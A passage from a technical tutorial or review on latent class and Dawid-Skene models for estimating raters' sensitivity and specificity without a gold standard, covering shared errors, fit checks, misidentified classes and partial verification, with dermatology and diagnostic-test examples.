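In the exam model, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2, and 27% at difficulty 3. An older model called GLAD multiplies ability by a factor that shrinks towards zero for hard cases, so a good rater's accuracy on a yes-or-no question falls towards 50% but never below it. GLAD can describe a blurred image on which experts have to guess, but not a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole and misleads most of them. The exam model can describe such a melanoma, but it can't identify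 one from the labels alone, because an easy mole that most raters recognised explains the same votes better.

Difficulty models also need an extra unknown for every case. On a panel of four, the votes on a sign can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, which gives little information about how hard an image is. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted their models with and without the true answers on six collections of crowd labels. The two fits gave similar estimates of the raters' abilities on every collection except a set of photographs with only three labels each. Their estimates of case difficulty were less similar.

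They also compared the inferred labels with the true ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for perfect labels. These are three of the six collections.

| Collection | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Difficulty only | Difficulty and confusion matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Music genres | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
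| Everyday photographs | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.5 |

The animal images are probably the closest to dermatology, since the raters had to separate species that look alike. On these images, modelling which species each rater confuses helped more than modelling which images were hard, and adding image difficulty to the Dawid-Skene model gained only 0.3 points. Each of the 20 raters labelled about 2,600 images, far more than most dermatologists would.

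GLAD is awkward to use for rare signs because it gives each rater a single ability for both classes. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) contrasts this with Dawid-Skene, which allows each rater a different error rate for each class but does not account for how difficult each case is.

Error rates can also depend on visible features of the case. Egami and Shin allow for this and require raters' errors to be independent only among cases with the same features. This is more realistic, but it requires measuring the right features, and *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* warns that it becomes harder to tell whether the labels are enough to determine the error rates. A few hundred skin images are probably too few to fit such a model.

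### Letting the image help decide the label

The basic model does not use the image. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) adds information from the image by training a classifier in the same EM loop that estimates the raters' error rates. The classifier is logistic regression, which turns measurements of a lesion, such as its shape, into a probability of cancer.

The algorithm starts by giving each lesion the share of raters who called it malignant. It uses these probabilities as weights to calculate every rater's sensitivity and specificity, as in ordinary EM, and also trains the classifier on them. The classifier then predicts a probability pᵢ for each lesion, and this takes the place of the prevalence in the next E-step:

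log-odds of cancer = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) + the sum of the raters' log likelihood ratios

The algorithm then uses the new probabilities to recalculate the error rates and retrain the classifier, and the loop continues until the values converge.

The classifier's estimate can change a label. In the earlier example, half of all cases were positive, and an expert's yes outweighed two weaker raters' noes, giving a probability of 0.85. If the classifier estimates a 10% chance of cancer for that lesion instead of 50%, the log-odds fall from 1.71 to −0.49 and the probability drops to 0.38.

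Raykar and colleagues tested the method on breast MRI scans of 75 lesions. Biopsy had shown that 28 were malignant. Four radiologists graded each lesion from 1 to 5, and grades 4 and 5 counted as malignant. The classifier used eight measurements of each lesion. To test it on a lesion, the researchers first trained it on the other 74. They measured its performance by *AUC*, the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one.

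| | AUC against biopsy |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on biopsy results | 0.909 |
| Classifier trained jointly with EM | 0.879 |
| Classifier trained on majority votes | 0.828 |
| Labels from joint EM | 0.944 |
| Labels from the share of votes | 0.937 |

Joint training recovered more than half of the AUC that the classifier lost by learning from majority votes instead of biopsies. But with so few lesions, each classifier's AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so chance may explain part of the gain. The labels themselves barely improved. Their AUC rose by 0.007, which is equivalent to ranking about nine more of the 1,316 possible pairs of a malignant and a benign lesion correctly.

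The method improved the labels more when Raykar and colleagues kept all five grades. They replaced the scale with four yes-or-no questions, such as "is the grade above 3?", and combined the answers. EM gave 24 of the 28 malignant lesions a grade of 4 or 5, compared with 20 for the majority vote, but raised one more false alarm than the majority vote among the benign lesions. Splitting the scale this way respects its order, but the answers can contradict each other because each question is fitted separately. *AGORA* shows that if the quality behind the grades is continuous, the Dawid-Skene model converges to the closest approximation it can make with discrete classes, and more cases won't remove the remaining error.

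Raykar and colleagues tested whether the joint loop itself helps by simulating five radiologists' votes on 2,115 biopsy-proven regions on mammograms. The inferred labels reached an AUC of 0.972 with the joint method and 0.921 when EM combined the votes before classifier training. However, the simulated radiologists made independent errors, which suits the method.

Results on labels from real crowds have been mixed. Wullschleger and colleagues trained neural networks jointly with their rater models. On the music genres, joint training raised the network's F1 score from 63.5 with majority-vote labels to 68.3. On the look-alike animals, the score was 79.8 with majority-vote labels, 78.4 with joint training and 81.9 with ordinary Dawid-Skene labels. They didn't tune any method's settings, and tuning might have changed the order.

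Researchers continue to build on the idea. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) similarly alternates between estimating the labels, the raters' confusion matrices and a classifier. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, replaces the shared prevalence with a probability for each slide, based on its image. Its only rater is an AI model that labels several views of a slide, and the system counts those votes as one observation.

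### When the labels favour a similar classifier

Raykar and colleagues suggest using the final probabilities to measure the sensitivity and specificity of other classifiers. This is risky if the classifier under test resembles the one that helped to make the labels. When the raters' votes cancel out, the first classifier alone determines the label, and a similar classifier will match that label whether or not it is correct.

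Suppose raters agree on 800 of 1,000 lesions, and their labels there are correct. On the other 200 their votes cancel out, so the classifier's prediction determines the label. Two AI systems each have a true accuracy of 86%, being right on 720 of the agreed lesions and 140 of the disputed ones. One is a near copy of the classifier, so it matches all 200 disputed labels and scores 92%. The other makes different mistakes and matches only about 116 of the disputed labels, so it scores about 84%, eight points lower, even though the two systems are equally accurate.

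Testing on new images doesn't remove the bias if the same classifier helps label them. It is safer to use joint labels only for training and to calculate the test labels from the raters' answers alone.

A classifier can have a smaller role when only two raters are available. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses one to divide the images into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Two raters are then enough if prevalence differs between the groups, as Walter and Irwig described for two groups of patients.

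The method assumes that the raters' error rates are the same in both groups. This is doubtful for skin lesions, because a cancer that a classifier scores low may well be harder for a dermatologist to recognise too. Suppose two dermatologists detect 90% of the cancers in the high-score group and 70% in the low-score group, with a specificity of 90% in both. If the true prevalences are 60% and 10%, the method will estimate a sensitivity of 91% for both groups and a prevalence of 5.4% in the low-score group. The estimate would miss nearly half of the cancers that the classifier scored low, making the classifier look more accurate than it is.

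### Choosing a variant

| Data | Variant to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | Two groups of images with different prevalence | Raters may err more in one group |
| Three to five raters, a list of signs | A yes-or-no model for each sign, with priors | The combined signs may not fit together |
| Three to five raters, a few common diagnoses | Full confusion matrices with priors | Rare mix-ups remain uncertain |
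| The same panel, with some rare diagnoses | Partial pooling, or one accuracy per rater and diagnosis | One rater's unusual mistakes may disappear |
| Hundreds of diagnoses | Merged categories | Each category mixes easy and hard cases |
| Many labels per image, or thousands per rater | Difficulty combined with confusion matrices | Difficulty estimates are unreliable |
| Labels needed only to train a classifier | Joint estimation | The labels favour similar classifiers in a test |

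## Checking whether the experts' errors are independent

The Dawid-Skene model assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among images of the same true class, one dermatologist's error does not make another's more or less likely. The model therefore counts a mistake shared by two dermatologists as two separate pieces of evidence. If the assumption holds, two dermatologists with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ should both recognise a sign in a share s₁ × s₂ of the images that truly show it.

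### Why dermatologists make the same mistakes

Dermatologists' errors can be correlated even if they never confer, because some images are harder than others. Suppose half of the images with a sign are clear, and each dermatologist recognises the sign in 95% of them. The other half are blurred or show a borderline lesion, and each dermatologist recognises the sign in only 55%. Each dermatologist's overall sensitivity is then 75%. If their errors were independent, two dermatologists would both miss the sign in 25% × 25% = 6.25% of these images. Instead, both miss it in 10.25%, because most of their misses are on the hard images.

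*Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) lists similar problems with tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Several tests may miss the same mild infections, and a second illness can cause false positives on tests that work in similar ways. Likewise, a harmless growth that looks like a melanoma could cause several dermatologists to make the same false-positive diagnosis.

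Shared training is another likely cause, as Walter and Irwig warned, but it can be hard to guess from people's careers who thinks alike. *Identifying clusters of raters* (2025) found four groups among 61 people who judged tooth wear, with the members of each group sharing a notion of the diagnosis. One group of 15 gave a positive answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 47% for a group of six. The group of 15, which was also the most accurate, consisted of five students, five specialists and five non-specialists.

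AI raters can share errors too, as Signer and colleagues' models did on the scalp images.

### How shared errors inflate estimated accuracy

The model attributes all agreement beyond chance to the true state of the image. If errors can coincide, the covariance between two raters' labels has three parts:

cov₁₂ = ρ(1 − ρ)d₁d₂ + ρe₁ + (1 − ρ)e₀

Here ρ is the prevalence and d is a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as in the closed-form solution. The new terms, e₁ and e₀, are the covariances between the two raters' labels among truly positive and truly negative images, respectively. The Dawid-Skene model sets both to zero, so when they are positive, the extra agreement inflates its estimates of d₁ and d₂.

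Suppose three dermatologists each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and half the images show the sign. The first two trained together, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, while the third errs independently. With unlimited images, the model will estimate that the first two are 91% accurate and the third only 72%. When the first two say yes and the third says no, it will put the probability that the sign is present at 98%, although the true probability is 60%. The labels would not reveal the mistake, because three raters' labels provide only as many independent proportions as the model has parameters, so the model can fit them exactly.

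### Three hearing tests and a hidden gold standard

Pepe and Janes show how large the damage can be. They had yes-or-no results from three hearing-impairment tests for each of 666 subjects, and a gold standard for who was really impaired. They fitted the model to the three tests alone and then compared its estimates with the gold standard.

| | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
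| Test 1, false positives | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Test 2, false positives | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Test 3, false positives | 31.2% | 53.7% |
| Test 1, false negatives | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Test 2, false negatives | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Test 3, false negatives | 10.2% | 24.9% |

A false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, and a false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity. The model underestimated all six error rates. Its estimate of test 1's false-positive rate was less than a third of the true value.

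The probabilities for individual subjects were also far too confident.

| Tests 1, 2, 3 | Subjects | Model's probability of impairment | Share truly impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 162 | 1% | 23% |
| no, no, yes | 85 | 14% | 32% |
| no, yes, no | 29 | 15% | 21% |
| yes, no, no | 31 | 24% | 35% |
| no, yes, yes | 50 | 78% | 44% |
| yes, no, yes | 75 | 86% | 37% |
| yes, yes, no | 27 | 87% | 52% |
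| yes, yes, yes | 207 | 99% | 63% |

These probabilities imply that a subject should be called impaired if at least two tests are positive. This rule had a false-positive rate of 42% and a false-negative rate of 30%, so it was hardly better than test 1 alone.

The tests often made errors on the same subjects. All three wrongly flagged the same 76 of the 389 unimpaired subjects, compared with about 30 expected if their errors were independent. All three missed the same 38 of the 277 impaired subjects, compared with about nine expected. Pepe and Janes used the gold standard to test for independence and got a statistic of 169.4, which would average about 6 if the errors were independent.

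The estimates were so far off because the model attributed all of the covariance between tests 1 and 2 to the tests' accuracy. The covariance formula shows that only about 15% of it comes from the true state of the subjects' hearing, and the rest comes from shared errors.

The hearing tests were poor, with specificities between 46% and 64%. Dermatologists who recognise basal cell carcinoma well would agree mainly because they are right, so shared errors would bias their estimated accuracy less. The spoke-wheel pattern is much harder for experts to recognise, so the bias there could be closer to that in the hearing data. Pepe and Janes "caution strongly" against using the model with only three tests.

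### Looking for shared errors in the labels

Four raters leave six spare facts for checking the model of a yes-or-no label. A *goodness-of-fit* test compares the number of images with each of the 16 possible patterns of answers (O) with the number the fitted model predicts (E). The usual statistic is

χ² = the sum of (O − E)² / E over all patterns

If the model is right, χ² with six degrees of freedom exceeds 12.6 in about 5% of samples, so a larger value suggests that the model may be wrong. A related statistic, G², is twice the sum of O × ln(O/E), where O is the observed count and E is the expected count.

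Another check is to compute the *residual correlation* for each pair of raters, which is the observed correlation between their labels minus the correlation that the fitted model predicts. If the raters' errors are independent, it should be near zero for every pair. A large positive value doesn't reliably identify the two raters who share errors, because it can easily occur for a different pair.

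Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tried these checks on simulated data in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated results for four tests, with the errors of tests 1 and 2 linked only among diseased patients. They varied the sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000 patients), the prevalence, the tests' accuracy and the strength of the link, which gave 504 combinations. They generated 1,000 data sets for each combination and fitted the ordinary independence model to every data set.

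The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2. The median error was 9.4 percentage points, and the middle 95% of errors ran from −0.3 to 39.7 points. The 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, coverage fell to about 5%, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true values.

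The checks often missed the problem, and when they flagged a pair of tests, it was usually the wrong pair. The last two columns use the pairwise versions of χ² and G².

| Check | Detected a poor fit, all samples | Detected a poor fit, 500 patients | Flagged tests 1 and 2 (linked) | Flagged tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation | 74.3% | 58.5% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
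| G² | 64.5% | 42.1% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² | 67.5% | 50.7% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

One simulated setting shows how this happens. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The linked tests agreed on 87% of patients, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model's estimates shifted to fit the strongest agreement, and it predicted 86% for the linked pair. This also lowered the estimated specificities of tests 3 and 4, so the model predicted that they would agree on 79% of patients instead of 82%. The poor fit therefore appeared between tests 3 and 4, even though they had no shared errors.

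The pairwise checks worked when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. The strongest agreement was then between tests 3 and 4, so the model fitted it correctly, and the excess agreement between tests 1 and 2 stood out. The estimates were also close to unbiased in those settings. An evaluator can't count on this, because evaluators usually fit the model to find out which raters are more accurate.

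Silva-Clavería and colleagues' panel labelled 204 images, well below the smallest sample in these simulations. A satisfactory fit on so few images would be weak evidence that the dermatologists' errors were independent. The evidence would be weaker still for rare signs, because several of the 16 patterns may occur once or never. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that standard tests of fit are unreliable with such sparse data. They got better results with a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model and checks whether the real data fit worse than most of them. But they still concluded that studies of typical size could miss important violations.

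### Models that allow for shared errors

An evaluator who suspects shared errors can add them to the model. A *fixed-effect model* adds a covariance e₁ for a chosen pair of raters, so the probability that both recognise a true sign becomes s₁s₂ + e₁. A *log-linear model* represents the dependence on a logarithmic scale, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Four raters form six pairs, so allowing every pair to share errors in both classes would add 12 unknowns, but the data can support at most six more. The evaluator must therefore choose which pairs to link or make further assumptions.

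A *random-effects model* needs fewer new unknowns. It gives each image a hidden score, u, which makes the image easier or harder for all the raters at once. In one version,

probability of recognising a true sign = Φ(a + bu)

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and u follows a bell curve around zero. With a = 1.4 and b = 1, a rater recognises the sign in 84% of images overall, but in 99% of those with u = 1 and 66% of those with u = −1. This resembles the difficulty models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested. In Beath, in *randomLCA*, the description of a free package that fits such models, the minimum is four raters.

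A *finite mixture model* instead assumes that every rater is always right about some images and can err independently on the rest.

Researchers often choose between models with an *information criterion*, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra unknowns. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

where L is the likelihood, p the number of unknowns and n the number of cases. Lower is better. With 204 images, each extra unknown has to raise ln L by about 2.7 to be worth including. Beath uses BIC but notes that nobody had evaluated these criteria for latent class models with random effects. In one of Beath's examples, on signs of a heart attack, a model with a continuous score and no separate classes had a lower BIC than the ordinary model with two classes. Beath kept two classes by assumption. For a skin sign that ranges from obvious to barely visible, the same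 result might be a reason to doubt that "present" and "absent" are distinct classes at all.

In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (July 2026) reported how well log-linear models correct the bias. They simulated four situations, based on tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease), childhood tuberculosis and melioidosis (a bacterial infection). For each situation, they generated the shared errors in three ways and used samples of 500, 2,000 and 5,000, which gave 36 scenarios with 1,250 data sets each.

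Adding the correct links reduced the bias substantially but didn't always remove it. In the tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 patients, the model overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7.2 points, even when it had the same form as the model that generated the data. The bias shrank with 5,000 patients, but few dermatology panels will label that many images.

In the HIV scenario, by contrast, the independence model fitted badly but its accuracy estimates were unbiased. Its average misfit score was 54 to 79, when a well-fitting model would score about 15. The estimates were probably unbiased because the two tests with linked errors were accompanied by two others that detected more than 99% of infections. A poor fit is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how wrong the accuracy estimates are.

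Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried to detect the links from the data. They included every possible pair and used *shrinkage priors*, which pull each link towards zero unless the data strongly support it. With 2,000 patients, the method always found the single linked pair in the HIV scenario, but it also flagged each unlinked pair 13% to 17% of the time. In the melioidosis scenario, where four of the five tests shared errors in both classes, it found only 13% to 15% of the links.

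### When different models fit equally well

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the best-fitting model may not be the right one. If a model has the wrong form of dependence, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, likelihood comparisons and other checks may not distinguish it from a model with a different form. Koukounari and colleagues, reviewing this research, write that choosing between the models is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

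Two models can fit equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. Suppose every dermatologist says yes to the same 30% of the images and no to another 50%. The other 20% are unclear, and each dermatologist independently says yes to half of them. One model counts the unclear images as showing the sign, and the other doesn't.

| | Unclear images show the sign | Unclear images do not |
|---|---|---|
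| Prevalence | 50% | 30% |
| Each dermatologist's sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Each dermatologist's specificity | 100% | 86% |

In the first model, the dermatologists miss some of the same signs, while in the second they raise some of the same false alarms. Both models predict exactly the same proportion of images for every pattern of answers, and would do so even with a hundred dermatologists. But the choice of model changes the inferred label for a fifth of the images.

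A similar choice can arise with real data. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) reanalysed five tests for melioidosis in 320 patients in Thailand. One was a culture, which tries to grow the bacteria from a sample, and they assumed it gave no false positives. The other four were blood tests for antibodies. They compared several models, including the following four.

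| Blood tests share errors among | Culture sensitivity | Specificity of one blood test (IHA) | Patients positive on all five tests (69 observed) | Patients negative on all five tests (60 observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 87% | 49 predicted | 55 predicted |
| Infected patients | 60% | 84% | 63 predicted | 50 predicted |
| Uninfected patients | 74% | 75% | 49 predicted | 62 predicted |
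| Both groups | 67% | 76% | 65 predicted | 58 predicted |

The independence model clearly predicted too few patients with five positive results. The last model made the best predictions overall, but the two before it were nearly as good, and the three models' estimates of the sensitivity of culture differ by up to 14 percentage points.

*Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, by Erosheva and Joutard, quotes Albert and Dodd's advice to report "a range of estimates from various models". For a dermatology panel, this could mean fitting one model in which the experts share errors on images that have the sign, another in which they share errors on images that don't, and a third in which they share errors on both. The evaluator could then mark every image whose label changes from one model to another. The range may still miss the true values. When Erosheva and Joutard simulated large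 samples in which some patients always got correct results, all four models they tried tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity.

Some researchers still assume independence. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (2026) assumed it for several river blindness tests, although they all detect antibodies to the same parasite protein and might well make the same errors. By contrast, *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* (2025), a study of tests for a gut infection, included a random effect for each patient.

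### Is a flawed model better than trusting one test?

Defenders of latent class models can reply that, without a gold standard, rejecting the model may be worse than using it, because the evaluator may end up treating one imperfect test, or one senior dermatologist, as always right.

Keddie and colleagues compared these options in simulations. For each of four situations, they generated 1,000 data sets, each with five tests and 500 patients, half of them infected. Four tests resembled the blood tests and could share errors, while the fifth resembled a culture and erred independently. All five had a sensitivity of 65% for a typical patient, and the culture had a specificity of 99%.

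When the culture was treated as perfect, the blood tests' specificity was underestimated by 10 to 20 points, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The independence model's intervals for that specificity contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the blood tests shared errors. But when the blood tests shared errors among infected patients, the model's intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. Allowing for those shared errors raised this to 97%, and reduced precision by no more than 2% when no errors were shared. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether they exist. They also conclude that the independence model is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

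The hearing data are an exception. Suppose an evaluator had treated test 1 as perfect and measured the other two tests against it.

| | True value | Independence model | Test 1 treated as perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2, false positives | 36.0% | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| Test 2, false negatives | 37.5% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| Test 3, false positives | 53.7% | 31.2% | 41.4% |
| Test 3, false negatives | 24.9% | 10.2% | 17.1% |

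Every estimate for tests 2 and 3 is closer to the truth than the model's. The same is true for the other two tests if test 2 or test 3 is treated as perfect. The test treated as perfect gets error rates of zero, which is worse than the model's estimate for that test.

The difference is probably that Keddie and colleagues' simulations included a test whose errors were unrelated to the others', while all three hearing tests shared errors. A dermatology panel in which everyone labels the same photograph may be more like the hearing tests. Having at least one dermatologist examine the patient in person, or label a separate photograph of the same lesion, would remove one source of shared error.

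## Checking whether the inferred class is the disease

A Dawid-Skene model can fit the labels perfectly and still sort lesions into the wrong two groups. EM finds the split that best explains which dermatologists agreed on which lesions. The likelihood contains no information about which lesions are melanoma, and the analyst gives one of the groups that name afterwards. If dermatologists mainly react to dark, irregular lesions, the best split will separate those lesions from the rest, whether or not they are cancers.

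Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, writes U for the latent class and V for the true class, and gives an example in which university records showed V. In that example, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. They fitted the usual independence model to the answers, then checked the records to see who had received a D or an F.

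| Question | False negatives, model | False negatives, records | False positives, model | False positives, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Ever an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

These rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had a D or an F, but that only about 45% of all the graduates were in the model's class. Probably a quarter of those with a bad grade had forgotten it or wouldn't admit it, however the question was worded. The class therefore consisted of graduates who would admit to a bad grade, not everyone who had one.

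### Melanomas that look benign to everyone

The same thing can happen with skin lesions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and 20 of those look benign to every dermatologist.

| | Lesions | Share that each dermatologist flags |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas that look malignant | 80 | 90% |
| Melanomas that look benign | 20 | 5% |
| Benign lesions | 900 | 5% |

The last two groups have the same distribution of labels, so the model merges them. It fits the labels perfectly with a prevalence of 8%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The specificity is right, but the true prevalence is 10%. Each dermatologist flags 72 of the 80 obvious melanomas and, on average, one of the 20 hidden ones, so the true sensitivity is 73%.

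The dermatologists share errors, with any two of them both missing about 19% of the melanomas, compared with 7% if their errors were independent. But the checks for shared errors compare the labels with the model's inferred classes, and the labels are independent within those classes. No test of fit can therefore detect the shared errors, however many lesions the panel labels.

More dermatologists of the same kind would make the model more confident without making it more accurate. With four dermatologists, all four answer "no" to melanoma for about 749 lesions. The model estimates the probability of melanoma for each of these lesions at about one in 94,000, but the true probability is one in 46. With a hundred dermatologists, it would label nearly all the obvious melanomas correctly and nearly all the hidden ones as benign.

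### When the model's error rates are too low

In both examples the model made the raters look better than they were. Uebersax showed in 1988 that this must happen under two conditions. Write Y for a rater's label (1 for yes, 0 for no). The rater's false-positive and false-negative rates are α and β, with a subscript for the class that counts as correct:

α_U = P(Y = 1 | U = 0) and β_U = P(Y = 0 | U = 1)

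α_V = P(Y = 1 | V = 0) and β_V = P(Y = 0 | V = 1)

The first condition is that the rater says yes at least as often in the positive latent class as in the negative one:

α_U + β_U ≤ 1

The second is that once we know a lesion's latent class, its true diagnosis tells us nothing more about the labels:

P(Y | U, V) = P(Y | U)

If both hold, α_V ≥ α_U and β_V ≥ β_U, so neither of the model's error rates is higher than the true one.

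The proof takes a few lines. Let m be the share of melanomas that the model's negative class contains. By the second condition, the rater misses a share β_U of the melanomas in the positive class and a share 1 − α_U of those in the negative class. So

β_V = (1 − m) × β_U + m × (1 − α_U)

The first condition makes 1 − α_U at least as large as β_U, so the average can't be lower than β_U. In the melanoma example, m is 20% and the formula gives 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 27%. Setting m to 25% for the graduates reproduces all three of their actual false-negative rates to within a percentage point. The same argument works for false positives. The hearing tests also fit the pattern, since the model underestimated their error rates throughout.

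The result is about the error rates the model would give with unlimited data. Spencer divides the total error in an estimate into sampling error, error from a misspecified model or a faulty sample, and *invalidity*, which is the gap between α_U and α_V or between β_U and β_V. In the melanoma example, the first two are zero and the invalidity in the false-negative rate is 17 percentage points. Labelling more lesions reduces only the sampling error.

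The inequalities also apply to rates, not numbers of mistakes. The model implies that each dermatologist misses 8 melanomas and raises 46 false alarms, when the real numbers are 27 and 45. Spencer notes that at least one of the two counts will be too low, but an evaluator can't tell which from the result.

### When the result fails

An evaluator can check the first condition from the fitted error rates, but can't confirm the second from the labels alone because it involves the true diagnosis.

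The model can overestimate a rater's false-positive rate if that rater notices something the others can't see. Suppose three dermatologists label photographs of the 1,000 lesions, while a fourth examines the patients. The fourth recognises 90% of the melanomas, including 18 of the 20 hidden ones, and flags 5% of the benign lesions. The model's classes still reflect what the photographs show, so it counts those 18 correct diagnoses as false alarms and estimates the fourth dermatologist's false-positive rate at 6.8% instead of 5%.

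A second dermatologist who examined the patients would reveal the problem. The two would agree in flagging about 18 of the 920 benign-looking lesions, compared with about 4 if their labels were independent within the model's class, so the model would no longer fit perfectly.

A third kind of lesion can also break the condition. Suppose the 1,000 lesions are 100 melanomas, 100 harmless look-alikes and 800 ordinary moles, and each dermatologist flags a melanoma 90% of the time, a look-alike 50% of the time and an ordinary mole 5% of the time. A two-class model fits three dermatologists' labels exactly but gives these estimates.

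| | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15.9% | 10% |
| False negatives | 18.7% | 10% |
| False positives | 6.1% | 10% |
| Probability of melanoma if two of three say yes | 87% | 36% |

The model assigns many of the look-alikes to the melanoma class, then counts them as missed melanomas when the dermatologists don't flag them. Its estimate of the dermatologists' false-negative rate is therefore too high, the opposite of what Uebersax's result predicts. With a fourth dermatologist and 200 lesions, a standard χ² test would detect the misfit in only about one sample in ten.

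An evaluation of rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania prompted Schofield, Maze and colleagues to study extra hidden states of this sort in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing* (2021). They found that fitting two states when there are more can substantially bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, even when routine checks of fit can't detect the extra states.

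Models with different numbers of classes can fit the same real data. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* compares models of four cervical tests. A plain two-class model fitted very badly, but a two-class model with two links between tests passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.12), as did a three-class model with one link (p = 0.30).

Spencer extended Uebersax's result to raters whose error rates vary with features of the case, x. The true false-positive rate then has a lower bound:

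α_V ≥ α_U + min(0, A)

A = the sum over x of P(Y = 1 | U = 0, x) × [P(x | U = 1) − P(x | U = 0)]

A is how much the false-positive rate would change if the negative cases had the same mix of features as the positive ones. If false positives are more common on lesions that share features with cancers, A is positive and the original inequality holds. If A is negative, the true rate may be below the model's estimate, but by no more than the size of A.

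Spencer applied this to 271 criminal trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict and rated the evidence. The model estimated that judges would convict 37% of defendants in the "not guilty" class and that juries convicted 25%. A was −0.18 for judges, so their true rate could be as low as 19%. For juries, A was −0.003, so their true rate was at least about 25%, ignoring sampling error.

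The bound also requires that the features provide no further information about the true class once the latent class is known. A patient's age would probably violate this condition, because a harmless-looking lesion is more likely to be a melanoma in an older patient. Any hidden difficulty score must also be unrelated to the true class, which is doubtful if melanomas are harder to judge than moles.

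### Verifying some of the cases

Finding the hidden melanomas requires evidence that doesn't depend on how the lesions look in the photographs, such as biopsies, long enough follow-up of the patients, or another kind of test. Erosheva and Joutard think the best way to evaluate tests is with at least a partial gold standard.

Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, developed models for studies that verify only some of the cases. A verified case contributes to the likelihood the probability of its labels given its known class, and an unverified case contributes a sum over both classes. In the simplest version, the only change to EM is that the posterior of a biopsied lesion stays fixed at 1 or 0, while the E-step still estimates the others.

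Verified cases also make it easier to choose between models that fit the labels equally well, because they show directly how often two raters miss the same cancer. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Albert and Dodd considered both verification completely at random and verification that depended on the test results.

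The independence model can still give biased estimates under partial verification. Suppose four dermatologists label the 1,000 lesions with the 20 hidden melanomas, and surgeons biopsy 200 at random. The biopsies will find 20 melanomas on average, and each dermatologist's sensitivity on those will average the correct 73%. But if the evaluator fits the independence model to all 1,000 lesions, it will estimate a sensitivity of about 84%, because a split by appearance still fits the 800 lesions without biopsies better than a split by disease. The evaluator should therefore allow for shared errors, as Albert and Dodd did, and compare the model's estimates with those from the biopsied lesions alone.

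Koukounari and colleagues tested how large the verified share needs to be. They simulated five tests for schistosomiasis, with gold-standard results for none, 20% or 50% of patients. Without verification, the average error in estimated sensitivities ranged from −40 to +20 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had 250 patients, 8% prevalence and errors linked by a random effect. In one simulated sample, the estimated prevalence was 37.5%.

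Verifying 20% of patients helped a great deal, but biases of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity remained in small samples. With 1,000 patients, these biases could be negligible. When 50% of patients were verified, specificity had little bias whichever model the researchers fitted. Using the wrong model mattered much less than having no verified cases, especially for sensitivity.

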